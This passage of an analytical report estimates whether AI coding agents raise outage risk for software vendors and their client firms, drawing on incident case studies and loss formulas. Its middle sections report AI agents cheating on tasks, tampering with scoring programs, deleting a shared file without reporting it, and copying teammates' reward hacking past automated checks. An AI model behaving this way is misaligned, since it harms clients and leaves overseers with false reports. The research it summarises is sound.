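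The first two numbers are hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request rose to 3.4 times their old level and total incidents rose to only 1.6 times theirs, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, and hardly anyone thinks AI has caused that. The figures probably describe different groups of teams or average them in different ways, so neither should go into the formula.

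The rise from 5% to 6% is an input to DORA's financial model, not a measured result, but it helps show which part of the formula matters more. A vendor with 1,000 changes and a 5% failure rate has 50 failures. Doubling the changes brings that to 100, and the higher rate adds another 20. On these numbers, most of the increase comes from the vendor making more changes. To offset the doubling, the agent's code would have to improve enough to halve the failure rate, p, from 5% to 2.5%.

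Companies that sell tools to software teams publish newer figures, but these are weaker evidence because the companies choose what to report and their customers aren't a random sample. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than half of accepted code. In its report for the second quarter of 2026, DX found that change failure rates had become more volatile, with many organizations moving three percentage points above or below a benchmark of 4%. A vendor that makes 1,000 changes a month would have 10 failures at the low end of that range and 70 at the high end. Because the rates move in both directions, these swings don't imply a higher average.

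### How much the choice of model matters

There is no comparable field data on the other half of the formula, direct commands on live systems. The newest laboratory test is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

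Models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, so a vendor could cut the rate by more than two thirds by upgrading to Opus 5.5. The sample is small, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test therefore can't reliably rank the models with the lowest rates, but chance doesn't explain a gap between 4% and 63%.

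Cheating here means taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary. Some of it, such as tampering with the program that scores the agent, would not directly harm a client firm. Other cases closely resemble those in the incident catalogs. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

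To get from these percentages to q, a vendor would need two more numbers:

$$q = \Pr(\text{shortcut available}) \times \Pr(\text{agent takes it}) \times \Pr(\text{clients harmed})$$

Gray Swan measures only the middle probability, which is how often a model cheats when a tempting shortcut is available. Suppose a vendor's agents run 10,000 commands a month, one command in 100 offers a tempting shortcut, and one in ten of the shortcuts taken harms client firms. A model that cheats 4.1% of the time would then cause about five failures a year, and one that cheats 50.9% of the time would cause about 61. If tempting shortcuts were 100 times rarer, the second model would cause fewer than one a year. Nobody has published how often tempting shortcuts arise at any vendor or how often taking one harms clients, and these two probabilities probably vary more between vendors than the cheating rate does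 between good models.

This may also explain why the five models in the replications by Wang and colleagues did harm at broadly similar rates. A model that never cheats could still wipe a live database by running the tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and other records, also concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system.

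Rates for single agents may also be too low for vendors that run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94% went on to cheat, and 34% still cheated when they saw an AI reviewer reject it.

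In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The agents cheated by getting past an automated check and didn't delete anything, but the vendor increasingly relies on such checks to keep p low. If agents copy each other's ways around the checks, faulty changes would come in clusters, which a monthly average wouldn't show.

### The case for fewer failures

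Agents could also make vendors more reliable. Small vendors often have too few tests because writing them is dull and nobody has time, but an agent can write hundreds in an afternoon. It can also search old code for faults or read error logs overnight. Vendors can benefit even if agents write code no better than people do, as long as they use some of the time saved for checking.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 accepted pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in open-source Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging, but the data end in November 2025, so they predate the current models.

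Two things limit how far this comparison applies to vendors. Developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks. The comparison also covers only code that the project maintainers had accepted, and they had rejected 2,135 of the 9,428 agent pull requests in the wider dataset, about 23%. A vendor that releases everything its agent produces would presumably have a higher p.

Software teams also seem to be adapting. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the newsletter Confident Commit, draws on more than 22 million test and build runs from August 2026. The newsletter is published by CircleCI, which sells automated testing. Success rates on the main branch, the copy of the code from which teams usually release, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes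 as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo releases after its monthly changes more than doubled. CircleCI has an interest in showing that testing works, and a broken build is a fault that a check caught before any client firm saw it. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a steady decline in quality.

Repairing faults faster could help client firms as much as having fewer faults. A firm loses the same 20 hours of use to 40 half-hour outages as to 20 one-hour outages, so an agent that finds and undoes a bad change in minutes could offset a doubling in the number of outages. It would help much less with lost data or with data errors that nobody notices. It also wouldn't have helped PocketOS much, since most of that outage was spent waiting.

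An agent that can repair the live system at 3 am needs permission to change it, and that permission also lets the agent delete things. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on how narrowly the vendor can limit the permission. A tool that can only switch back to the previous release provides most of the benefit at little risk.

Small failures seem likely to become more frequent at vendors where output grows quickly. To prevent that, p would have to fall as fast as N rises, and no measurements so far show it falling that fast. For serious outages, the evidence doesn't support a prediction in either direction.

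### What data would settle it

The useful data would come from vendors: how many changes they released each month, how many commands agents ran with live access, and the start, end and cause of each outage that client firms noticed. The records should begin at least a year before the vendor adopted agents and include human mistakes, since the question is whether the total number of failures goes up. Another collection of user complaints wouldn't help, even one as large as the 3,607 reports in Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, because it would also lack a count of tasks.

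With such records, researchers could apply He and colleagues' study design to whole companies, comparing vendors that adopted agents at different times. This is quite feasible for minor outages. If a typical vendor has two a year and agents double that, comparing about a dozen vendors with agents to a dozen without would probably reveal the difference within a year.

Serious failures are much harder to study because they are rare. Suppose agents raise the invented 2% annual chance from the start to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need a year of records from about 1,100 vendors with agents and as many without. That is more than two fifths of the vertical SaaS companies that a16z counts in the United States, and vendors without agents are becoming scarce. By early 2026, He and colleagues had trouble finding developers at their company who worked without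 AI.

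## How one fault reaches all of a vendor's clients

A fault at a vendor can reach every client firm because the firms share one database and one program, and the vendor manages all their accounts from one administration system. Many vendors also hold access tokens that let their software act in the firms' accounts at other companies. A fault can spread through any of these, whether a person or an agent caused it, though the best-documented large cases didn't start with an agent's error.

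### The shared database and the shared program

In a typical multi-tenant database, one large table holds all the rental firms' bookings, and each row has a number that identifies the firm. Suppose an agent has to delete the canceled bookings of firm 212. Its command needs two conditions, "canceled" and "firm 212". If the agent leaves out the second, the database deletes every firm's canceled bookings, probably within seconds. A badly written search can also affect every firm, by using up the database's capacity so that their screens freeze.

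The database can block the faulty deletion if the vendor has limited each connection to one firm's rows. Vendors need some barrier of this kind anyway, to keep firms from reading each other's records. Atlassian (2022), which makes the project-tracking program Jira, writes that each client's data in its shared databases is "isolated and inaccessible to other tenants". But such barriers often don't apply to the vendor's own maintenance accounts, which have to work on every firm's rows, and an agent doing an operator's job may well use one of those accounts.

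A fault enters the shared program through a new version of the code or a new settings file. The vendor installs it once, and every firm gets it the next time one of its clerks opens a screen. An error in the deposit calculation then affects all the firms, even if their records are in separate databases. Slack, the workplace messaging service, traced more of its change-related incidents to the shared server code of its web app than to any other source.

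Testing can stop a bad version before release. After release, the spread stops only if some clients haven't received the new version yet. Some vendors stagger the rollout with a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for chosen clients and can turn it off again without another release.

### Dividing the clients into groups

A vendor can limit the damage by running several complete copies of its system, each with its own database and servers, and assigning a share of the clients to each copy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large hosting provider, calls the copies cells. In an example from AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture*, a system with ten cells still handles 90% of its requests when one cell fails.

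A vendor might divide its 4,000 client firms into 20 groups of 200, each with its own database. An agent that wipes one of these databases harms 200 firms and leaves the other 3,800 unaffected. But a single administration system creates, updates and removes the groups and moves firms between them, and a wrong command there can reach all 4,000 firms. A fault in the router, which sends each firm's requests to the right group, can also reach all of them. AWS describes the router as a single point of failure.

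Splitting clients into groups with separate databases changes the size of failures more than the average damage. Suppose a vendor has 4,000 client firms and each database has a 5% chance of a serious fault in any year (an invented figure). With one database for everyone, an average of 4,000 × 0.05 = 200 firms are affected each year. With 20 databases serving 200 firms each, the average is still 20 × 200 × 0.05 = 200. If the administration system also has a 1% chance of a fault that reaches every group, that adds only 40 firms a year to the average, but it causes practically all of the years in which all 4,000 firms are affected.

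AWS makes the same point about averages but argues that cells still improve reliability, because small systems are easier to test and quicker to repair. That is plausible, although AWS sells the hosting that vendors would use to run the extra copies. AWS acknowledges the drawbacks in its guide, including a more complex design, more infrastructure and specialized tools. A vendor with ten programmers might reasonably settle for three or four groups.

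AWS's *Control plane and data plane* advises building the groups so that they keep working when the administration system goes down. This protects the groups well if that system crashes, but not if it is running normally and carries out a wrong command.

An agent's passwords determine how far its mistakes can spread. If its password opens only group 7, a mistake can harm at most the 200 firms in that group. If the agent can find all 20 passwords on one machine, or one that opens the administration system, dividing clients into groups gives little protection. The agent could also repeat a mistaken cleanup in one group after another, using a valid password each time.

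### Release in stages, and faults that appear late

A vendor can also use groups to release a new version to a few clients first. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* describes waves of increasing size that start with a single server or cell. Programmers call the first stage a canary release. Vendors release in stages because even a fully automated release process can't detect every defect before real users' requests reach the new version, as Google's *Canarying Releases* explains.

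CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its clients' own computers. It released new versions of the program gradually, and clients could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not gradually roll out the frequently updated files that describe suspicious behavior, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). On July 19, 2024, one of those files made Windows computers crash.

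The fault had been in the program since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definition listed 21 inputs for a new type of rule, while the program supplied only 20. Nothing went wrong for almost five months because no rule examined the 21st input. A rule in the July file did, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The tool that checked the file had approved it on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be supplied.

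CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. It had reached about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike traced the outage to mistakes in its own code and checks, and no AI agent caused it. Computers crashed soon after loading the file, so releasing it to a few thousand of them first would very likely have let CrowdStrike catch the fault before it spread.

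Releasing a program in stages helps less if the data that triggers a fault can reach every client at once. Google released a new feature region by region in May 2025, but the faulty code never ran during the rollout because only a particular policy change would activate it, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes. Two weeks later, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and triggered the fault. Google concluded that a feature flag would have exposed the problem in staging, in a passage that the software vendor Ventrata reproduced on its status page.

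A slow-to-appear fault can defeat staged release even when the vendor does everything in order. Suppose the vendor with 20 groups updates one group, waits two hours, updates four more, waits another two hours and updates the remaining 15. The number of firms with the bad version when the fault first appears is

$$E(d) = 200 \times G(d)$$

where d is the delay between the first update and the first sign of trouble, and G(d) is the number of groups the vendor has updated by then. If the fault appears after one hour, 200 firms have it. After three hours, the figure is 1,000. A fault that takes six hours to appear is already at all 4,000, and each stage looked healthy when the vendor approved the next.

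Six hours is too short to catch some faults in rental software. A vendor might release a fault in the monthly invoice run on June 3 and not see it until June 30. Waiting a month at every stage would catch it, but a vendor that releases daily would then have dozens of versions queued. Running a month-end calculation on copied data before release would work better. If agents double the number of changes, as they may have done at the company in the previous section, the pressure to shorten the waits will probably grow.

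This happened on a large scale on October 29, 2025, at Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to clients' websites and applications. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a release that passed through every stage without the health checks detecting a problem. The servers loaded the bad settings normally, but a cleanup step caused a crash after the settings had spread worldwide.

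The release system had also saved the bad settings as the "last known good" copy, which it uses to undo a failed release. Recovery meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations and took about 4.5 hours. Ordinary software defects caused the failure. Microsoft has since made the servers finish all processing before the next stage starts, so that this kind of fault appears within ten seconds. It also lengthened the full rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45.

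The same service had a smaller outage 20 days earlier for a different reason. The staged system had blocked some faulty data, but engineers cleaning up stuck records by hand bypassed it. An agent with permission to clear stuck records could bypass it too.

### The administration system

Atlassian's outage of April 2022 shows how much damage one routine administrative job can do. The company wanted to remove an outdated app from its clients' sites, which hold all the products a client uses. The team requesting the removal gave the team running the script the IDs of whole sites instead of the app's IDs. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of ID and deleted whatever they belonged to without warning.

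Atlassian had taken precautions, and each one missed the error:

- Colleagues reviewed the script, but they looked at which command it called and not at the IDs.
- A trial in the test environment couldn't reveal the problem because the IDs didn't exist there.
- A first live run on 30 sites went well because its IDs came from an earlier, correct list.

The main run then deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 clients, in 23 minutes. The small first run was like a staged release, except that it used a different input list, so its success did not show whether the second list was correct.

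Monitoring raised no alarm because the script used the normal deletion process. The first client complained after eight minutes. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted roughly 300 sites by then, and stopping it would have saved more than 500 others. Atlassian didn't start its major-incident process until 16 minutes after the script had finished. The deletions resulted from a misunderstanding between people and from a script with too few safeguards, not from an agent's error. But Atlassian's interface had a similar weakness to the one at PocketOS's hosting provider, since both deleted anything with a valid ID.

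The interface could have stopped the spread by checking what kind of thing the ID referred to or by limiting deletions per hour. A delay before permanent deletion would have made the mistake easier to reverse. Atlassian blocked bulk site deletions after the outage. By November 2022, it had reduced the number of services that could delete anything and was preparing a delayed deletion for whole sites.

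### Tokens for the clients' other accounts

Client firms often connect the vendor's software to their e-mail, accounting or payment accounts. For each connection, the vendor stores an access token, usually an OAuth token, that gives access without the client's password. A rental vendor with 4,000 client firms and three connections per firm would hold 12,000 tokens, perhaps in a single store. Anyone who can read that store can reach the clients' accounts with other companies, even if the vendor has divided its own databases into groups.

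Thieves used this path in August 2025, targeting Drift, an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells for company websites. According to investigation findings in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, they had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, then got into Drift's AWS systems and took the clients' tokens. The published account of the theft includes no error by an AI agent.

From August 8 to at least August 18, the thieves used the tokens to export data from clients' accounts at Salesforce, whose software holds companies' sales and customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the thieves then searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems (*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Tokens stolen from one vendor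 could therefore help them break into systems at other companies too.

The permissions each client had given Drift limited the harm. The software company Elastic found no effect on its Salesforce records but did find one exposed e-mail account. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the active tokens for the Salesforce connection, which cut off that route for all clients at once. Some clients had connected Drift to other companies' services with keys they managed themselves. Salesloft could only advise them to revoke each key at the company that provided the service, and a small business such as a 40-car rental office might not know where to find the keys.

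The precautions spread the disruption further. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product, where investigators found only limited reconnaissance. Drift was offline from September 5 to September 16.

An agent could accidentally open the same path by leaving clients' tokens in an outside service's logs, as one agent in the GitHub reports did with a user's secrets. It could also use a valid token for the wrong purpose, for example by issuing refunds through every firm's payment account.

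### Why restoring the clients takes so long

Atlassian's script ran for 23 minutes, but the last clients got their sites back almost 14 days later, even though the company had good backups. Atlassian says no client permanently lost more than five minutes of data.

Repair was difficult because the deletion had affected fewer than 0.4% of clients. Their data was in the same databases as that of clients who were still using the service, so restoring a whole database to the morning of April 5 would have erased the other clients' later work. Staff had to extract each affected client's data from the backups and fit it into the live systems. By contrast, restoring PocketOS's whole database took half an hour. A fault that hits a few clients in a shared database can take longer to repair than one that destroys everything. Dividing clients into small groups also helps with this, because a vendor can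 restore a small group whole.

Atlassian's first method for restoring sites took about 70 steps, mostly one after another. It created a new site with a new ID, and staff then had to replace the old ID wherever other records or outside apps used it. Each batch of sites took about 48 hours, and the method restored 112 sites between April 5 and April 14. A second method kept the old IDs, which removed more than half of the steps, and restored 771 sites in about four days. By April 13, 49% of the affected users had their service back, according to Atlassian's updates for users.

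Clients also had to wait for people to check the restored sites. More than 450 support engineers helped, and then the clients had to do their own checks. Many clients couldn't report the problem in the usual way because the support form required the address of a working site. The script had also deleted their administrators' contact details, so Atlassian spent days working out whom to call.

A vendor can estimate how long its last client would wait with a simple formula:

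$$T = \frac{n \times h}{k}$$

Here n is the number of clients, h is the hours of work per client and k is the number of restorations that can run at once. If 4,000 firms each need two hours of work and 20 restorations can run at once, the last firm waits 400 hours, or almost 17 days of round-the-clock work. The last firm in a single group of 200 waits 20 hours. Automation can greatly reduce h, but a vendor that starts writing it on the day of the failure has to test it while clients wait.

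Withdrawing a fault doesn't repair what it has already broken. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but someone still had to fix each affected computer by hand unless the client could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online.

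Restored data may also come from different points in time. For 57 clients, Atlassian's staff restored some databases to an earlier point than others, and they found this only in a later audit. In a rental system, the payments might be restored to 8 am and the bookings to 6 am, so a customer who booked and paid at 7 am would have a payment on record but no booking.

Work done during the outage makes recovery harder. If a clerk gives car 14 to a walk-in customer on Saturday and writes it on paper, the restored system may still show car 14 as reserved for someone else. The vendor can't know which record is right without asking the office. Even though nobody had deleted anything in Salesloft's case, its staff planned to contact clients individually to reconcile their data before reconnecting them to Salesforce.

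### Wrong figures without an outage

A wrong price, tax or payroll figure can reach every client for weeks without causing an outage. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on running large systems, says data integrity might be defined by both access and accuracy. If a rental system applies last year's tax rate, its clients can still open all their records, but the tax in them is wrong.

Suppose an agent introduces that error in a new version, and each of the 4,000 firms issues 15 invoices a day. The system then produces 60,000 wrong invoices a day, or 600,000 in ten days. Staged release offers little protection if the health checks only detect error messages and slow responses, because a wrong tax calculation would cause neither. Azure Front Door's checks measured roughly those two things.

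The first alert may come from a customer. BestHub retells a 2012 case at Google Music, in which a user complained that some songs wouldn't play. Engineers repaired what looked like a small fault in the song data and only then found that a deletion program had been removing audio files. But a customer whose rental deposit is $6 too low probably has no reason to complain.

By the time anyone finds the error, it is in the backups. If the vendor keeps them for 30 days, as Atlassian did, and a client reports the wrong tax on day 40, every remaining copy contains wrong invoices. If the client reports it on day 10, a clean copy still exists, but restoring it would erase ten days of real bookings. The vendor has to keep the new records and recalculate the wrong figures in them. That works only if the system stored the inputs, such as the pickup date, the location and the rate the office agreed to.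 If it stored only the final amount, each office has to look through its own contracts for the missing details.

Payroll errors are worse in one respect, because they can carry over into later months. Some tax systems calculate each month's deduction from the total pay since the start of the year, so a wrong figure in March also distorts April's deduction, even if the vendor has repaired the program by then.

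Recalculating also corrects only the vendor's copy. The firms have already sent the invoices, released the deposits and perhaps filed a tax return. If the vendor's software uses stored tokens to send each day's sales to the firms' accounting programs, the wrong figures are in those programs too. The vendor may not have permission to change an entry there once a bookkeeper has closed the month.

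## What client firms and their customers lose

When a vendor's software fails, a client firm misses sales and then pays staff to put its records back in order. Working by hand saves some of the sales, and some customers come back later. A rough formula for one firm's loss, before any insurance or compensation, is

$$L = D \times m \times (1 - s) \times (1 - r) + H \times w$$

D is the length of the outage in days, and m is the firm's normal daily margin, meaning its revenue minus the costs that stop when a sale doesn't happen. The share of the margin that manual work saves is s, and r is the share of the remaining sales that the firm recovers later. H is the hours of rework, and w is the cost of each hour.

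Suppose a rental office takes in $4,000 a day at a 60% margin and its software is down for three days. The margin at stake is 3 × $4,000 × 0.6 = $7,200. If paper forms and phone calls save half of it, the office loses $3,600, and if a quarter of the lost business comes back the following week, the loss falls to $2,700. Forty hours of rework at $30 an hour add $1,200, for a total of $3,900. If the vendor has 500 client firms like this one, together they lose $1.95 million.

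These inputs are invented, but changing them shows which ones matter. An office that can't work by hand at all loses $6,600. An office that needs 200 hours of rework instead of 40 loses $8,700, even though its outage lasts no longer.

### The first hours

When an outage starts, nobody at the client firm knows whether it will last an hour or a week. Staff may spend the first morning restarting their own computers. Whether the firm recovers the lost sales depends mostly on what it sells.

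Small restaurants lost sales in September 2023 when the payments company Square had an outage. According to Restaurant Business, a combination of updates had stopped Square's systems from communicating properly, and the company found no evidence of hacking. A pizzeria in Cincinnati counted at least $651 in lost sales and nearly $90 in lost tips. SFist (2023) reported that Gumbo Social, a new restaurant in San Francisco, gave away gumbo when its terminal stopped working, and that its chef estimated the lost sales at $1,000 or more.

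Restaurants rarely make up missed lunch sales the next day, so r is close to zero for them. Some Blue Bottle coffee shops put up "Cash Only" signs. This is about the simplest form of manual work, but it saves only the sales to customers who carry cash. The two restaurants' losses aren't averages, since owners who lost little had no reason to post about it.

### Two weeks on paper at the car dealers

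Many car dealers in the United States and Canada run their sales, service appointments and accounts on software from CDK Global. On June 19, 2024, CDK suffered two cyberattacks in quick succession, and dealers began writing up orders by hand (Fortune, 2024). According to Quartz, most CDK systems were down from June 19 to July 5, and about half of US dealerships struggled to operate.

Dealers could still do part of their work, but one missing step could hold up a whole sale. A Chevrolet dealer outside Dallas sold four vehicles on the first day and could still deal with lenders, but the outage blocked other steps in a sale, according to Fortune (2024). Open Road Auto Group, with 19 dealerships in New York and New Jersey, used a CDK rival's main system but still couldn't deliver new cars because it relied on a separate CDK service to connect to the state offices that register vehicles.

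Asbury, a large dealer group, sold cars during the outage mainly through Clicklane, its online sales tool, which didn't depend on CDK, according to the earnings call in Statement Dog's *Asbury Automotive Group Inc (ABG) 2024 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2024). Asbury still estimated a loss of $0.95 to $1.15 per share. AutoNation, which has more than 300 locations, processed close to 60,000 repair orders by hand.

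Anderson Economic Group, a consulting firm, produced the most widely quoted estimate of the damage. *Damages from Malware, Cyberattacks, Software Breakdowns, and Data Theft* (Anderson, Weiss and Gumushian, 2024) puts it at $1.02 billion for 15,000 dealers, with 56,200 lost sales of new vehicles. The firm had forecast $944 million if the outage ran through a third week, and raised the figure after seeing June's sales results.

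### What the billion-dollar estimate counts

The estimate covers only direct losses to dealers. Gately (2024), in *CDK Global Cyberattack to Cost Auto Dealers More than $1 Billion*, lists the main items:

- lost earnings on new and used cars, and on service and parts
- extra staff, overtime and outside IT help
- interest on the loans that finance cars and parts waiting for sale, and other financing costs

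According to the trade notice *Cyber Attack Cost Dealers $944 Million*, the figure for lost car sales already accounts for buyers who only delayed their purchases. This means Anderson's firm had already applied r in the formula.

The $1.02 billion loss works out to about $18,000 for each of the 56,200 lost sales, far more than a dealer normally earns on a new car. The average price was about $45,000, according to CBS News. So a large part of the loss must come from used cars, the workshop and extra costs. Anderson and colleagues describe staffing and IT costs as a big part of the total.

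The estimate omits heavy-truck dealers and the harm to car buyers. According to NTD, it also leaves out damage to dealers' reputations, the consequences of stolen customer data, and legal disputes. The total therefore understates the full harm. It may still overstate the harm to the economy as a whole, because when a buyer switched to a dealer with working software, that dealer gained the sale the first one lost.

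The average is $68,000 per dealer, or about $4,250 for each of the 16 days from June 19 to July 5. But The Banks Report's *The Impact of the CDK Hack Will Take Years to Play Out* estimates that only 9,000 to 9,500 new-car dealers in the United States used CDK's main system. If they had borne the whole loss, their average would be about $110,000. Their actual average is probably between these two figures, since Canadian dealers and users of CDK's other services also lost money.

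Large dealers lost more per location. AutoNation estimated its loss from the disruption at $1.55 per share, according to *AutoNation's earnings fall short after dealership disruption caused by CDK Global cyberattack*. Its net income of $130.2 million was $3.20 per share, so the loss was roughly $63 million, or about $200,000 per location. A small independent dealer would have lost much less in dollars, though not necessarily as a share of its income.

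Anderson and colleagues say that such disclosures confirm the size of the estimate. The disclosures support it only loosely, because they come from a few large groups and mostly cover the period up to June 30. The consulting firm also provides expert testimony in cases involving car dealers, which gives it some interest in counting dealers' losses thoroughly.

Wards Auto, which tracks vehicle sales, provides a better check. It initially estimated that 50,000 sales were lost in June, as quoted by Calculated Risk (2024) in *Vehicles Sales Decrease to 15.3 million SAAR in June due to Cyberattack*. That is close to 56,200, especially since the higher figure also includes the first days of July.

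Anderson's firm estimated losses of more than $600 million in the first two weeks, or about $300 million a week, and its forecast for the third week was only slightly higher. This fits the formula, in which the loss grows in proportion to the number of days. However, the weekly figures come from the firm's own model, which would produce the same pattern if it assumed a constant daily loss.

### After the service returns

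Client firms can have weeks of trouble after the vendor's main system is running again. Sonic Automotive, another dealer group, had regained access to CDK's systems by August 5, but it reported disruptions throughout July to its tools for customer inquiries and inventory and to its connections with other companies' software. Sonic estimated that the outage reduced its second-quarter income by about $30 million before tax. In mid-July, AutoNation expected to need until the end of the month to restore everything.

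During this period the firm does the rework alongside its normal work. A clerk has to type in two weeks of paper contracts while new customers wait at the counter, and the paper may contain mistakes that the software would have rejected. If staff work these hours as overtime, w is higher than the normal wage.

Analysts expected carmakers and dealers to recoup most of the lost sales in July, Insurance Journal (2024) reported, but forecasts made later that month don't really support this. Wards estimated that the attack had lowered June's annualized sales rate by 600,000, to 15.3 million, which equals about 50,000 lost sales in June. Without the attack, the rate would have been about 15.9 million. To make up all 50,000 sales in July, that month's rate would have had to reach about 16.5 million.

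Cox Automotive (2024) forecast that new cars would sell at an annual rate of 16.0 million in July. That is 100,000 above the rate without the attack, or about 8,000 extra cars that month, roughly a sixth of the sales lost in June. Some buyers may have come back in August or later, and July might have been a weak month anyway. Used-car sales rose noticeably in July. Cox Automotive attributed the rise partly to recovered June sales, but warned that the outage had also distorted the sales data.

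If even car buyers return slowly, the quarter assumed for the rental office may be too generous, because a family that needed a car for a Saturday wedding won't need one the following Wednesday.

Some losses are permanent because a record is never recovered. PocketOS's client firms had to reconstruct their bookings until their data returned, and any they missed could leave a customer at the counter without a car. An office that loses the only proof of ten unpaid invoices averaging $300 could lose another $3,000, which the formula doesn't include. Losing a photo of a scratched bumper could cost it the repair bill.

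A business can also lose money when its records survive but it cannot use them before a deadline. In 2024, insurers rejected bills that medical practices had been unable to send on time.

### When payments stop

Change Healthcare runs a clearinghouse, a service that passes bills from medical practices to health insurers and reports back on payments. A cyberattack disrupted it on February 21, 2024. Doctors could still treat patients, so most practices had earned income but did not have the cash.

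The formula understates the loss in this case. It counts a payment that arrives two months late as fully recovered, so r is 1 and the only loss counted is the rework. But the practice still has to pay its nurses while it waits for the money.

The American Medical Association's *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024) reports a survey of more than 1,400 people, mostly from practices with ten or fewer physicians, conducted between March 26 and April 3. Respondents could skip questions, so each percentage covers only those who answered that question. Unpaid claims had cost 80% of them revenue, and 85% had needed extra staff time. To keep going, 55% had used personal funds. The survey also found that 44% couldn't buy supplies and 31% couldn't make payroll, but only 15% had cut their office hours.

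The association ran a second survey from April 19 to 24, after UnitedHealth Group, Change Healthcare's owner, announced that services were returning. In the results, also titled *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024), 85% of respondents still had disrupted claim payments. About 26% said that revenue in the previous week had been more than 70% below normal, and 29% were relying on private bank loans. Insurers had denied claims from 27% of respondents' practices for missing filing deadlines.

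These percentages don't describe medical practices in general. The College of American Pathologists' *80% of Practices Report Lost Revenue in AMA Change Healthcare Cyberattack Survey* notes that the first survey used a convenience sample, and a practice close to bankruptcy has more reason to respond than one the attack barely affected. The two surveys also reached different people, so the rise in missed payrolls from 31% to 34% doesn't show that the problem got worse. The counts still give a minimum. About 240 of the 786 people who answered the first survey's payroll question said their practice couldn't pay its staff.

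In the first survey, 48% of those who answered the question had engaged another clearinghouse. One practice paid about $10,000 to set up a backup. Another had to rework 9,000 claims that were denied when it switched. Among respondents who hadn't switched by late April, 54% named the time it would take as a main obstacle, and 32% said their own records or practice software didn't support the change. A rental office would have similar trouble moving to a new vendor during an outage, especially if it couldn't export its bookings first.

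### How long small firms' cash lasts

JPMorganChase's *Small business snapshot* (2026) covers 2.1 million small businesses that banked with Chase in 2025. The median firm's balances would cover its average spending for 17.6 days if no money came in.

Half the firms therefore had less than 17.6 days of cash in reserve. Among the large cities that the JPMorganChase Institute compares, the median ranged from about 16 days in Las Vegas to 23 in Seattle. In 2015 data, the median was 16 days for restaurants and 27 for all small businesses, according to NFIB, an association of small businesses. The samples have changed since then, so the drop from 27 to 17.6 doesn't prove that firms have become poorer.

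An outage rarely stops all income. For a firm that normally spends about as much as it takes in, a simple estimate is

$$\text{days until the cash is gone} = \frac{\text{cash buffer days}}{\text{share of income lost}}$$

A firm with the median cash buffer of 17.6 days that loses 70% of its income runs out of cash after about 25 days (17.6 / 0.7). The second survey of medical practices began 58 days after the attack on Change Healthcare, more than a month after such a practice would have run out. It isn't surprising, then, that so many owners had turned to their own savings.

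The estimate is too pessimistic for firms that can cut spending, delay paying suppliers or borrow, and too optimistic for those with a large payment due that week, such as rent or wages. The typical firm in the Chase sample is also much smaller than the invented rental office. Median revenue in the sample was $125,200 a year, or about $340 a day.

A firm is unlikely to run out of cash in an outage of two or three days. The rental office that keeps half its business going by hand would use up a day and a half of its cash buffer in three days. Running out becomes a danger when recovery takes weeks or the firm was already short of money. A restaurant with four days of cash after a bad winter could fail in an outage that costs its neighbor a few hundred dollars.

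Much of the help after the attack on Change Healthcare came from its parent company. UnitedHealth had advanced nearly $4.7 billion to healthcare providers by April 3, according to McKeon's *Physicians report widespread financial turmoil due to Change Healthcare cyberattack*. But only about a quarter of those who answered a survey question on assistance had received any from UnitedHealth or its subsidiary Optum. A rental software vendor with ten programmers couldn't lend its client firms anything on that scale and might be short of cash itself.

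### Shops that had never dealt with the vendor

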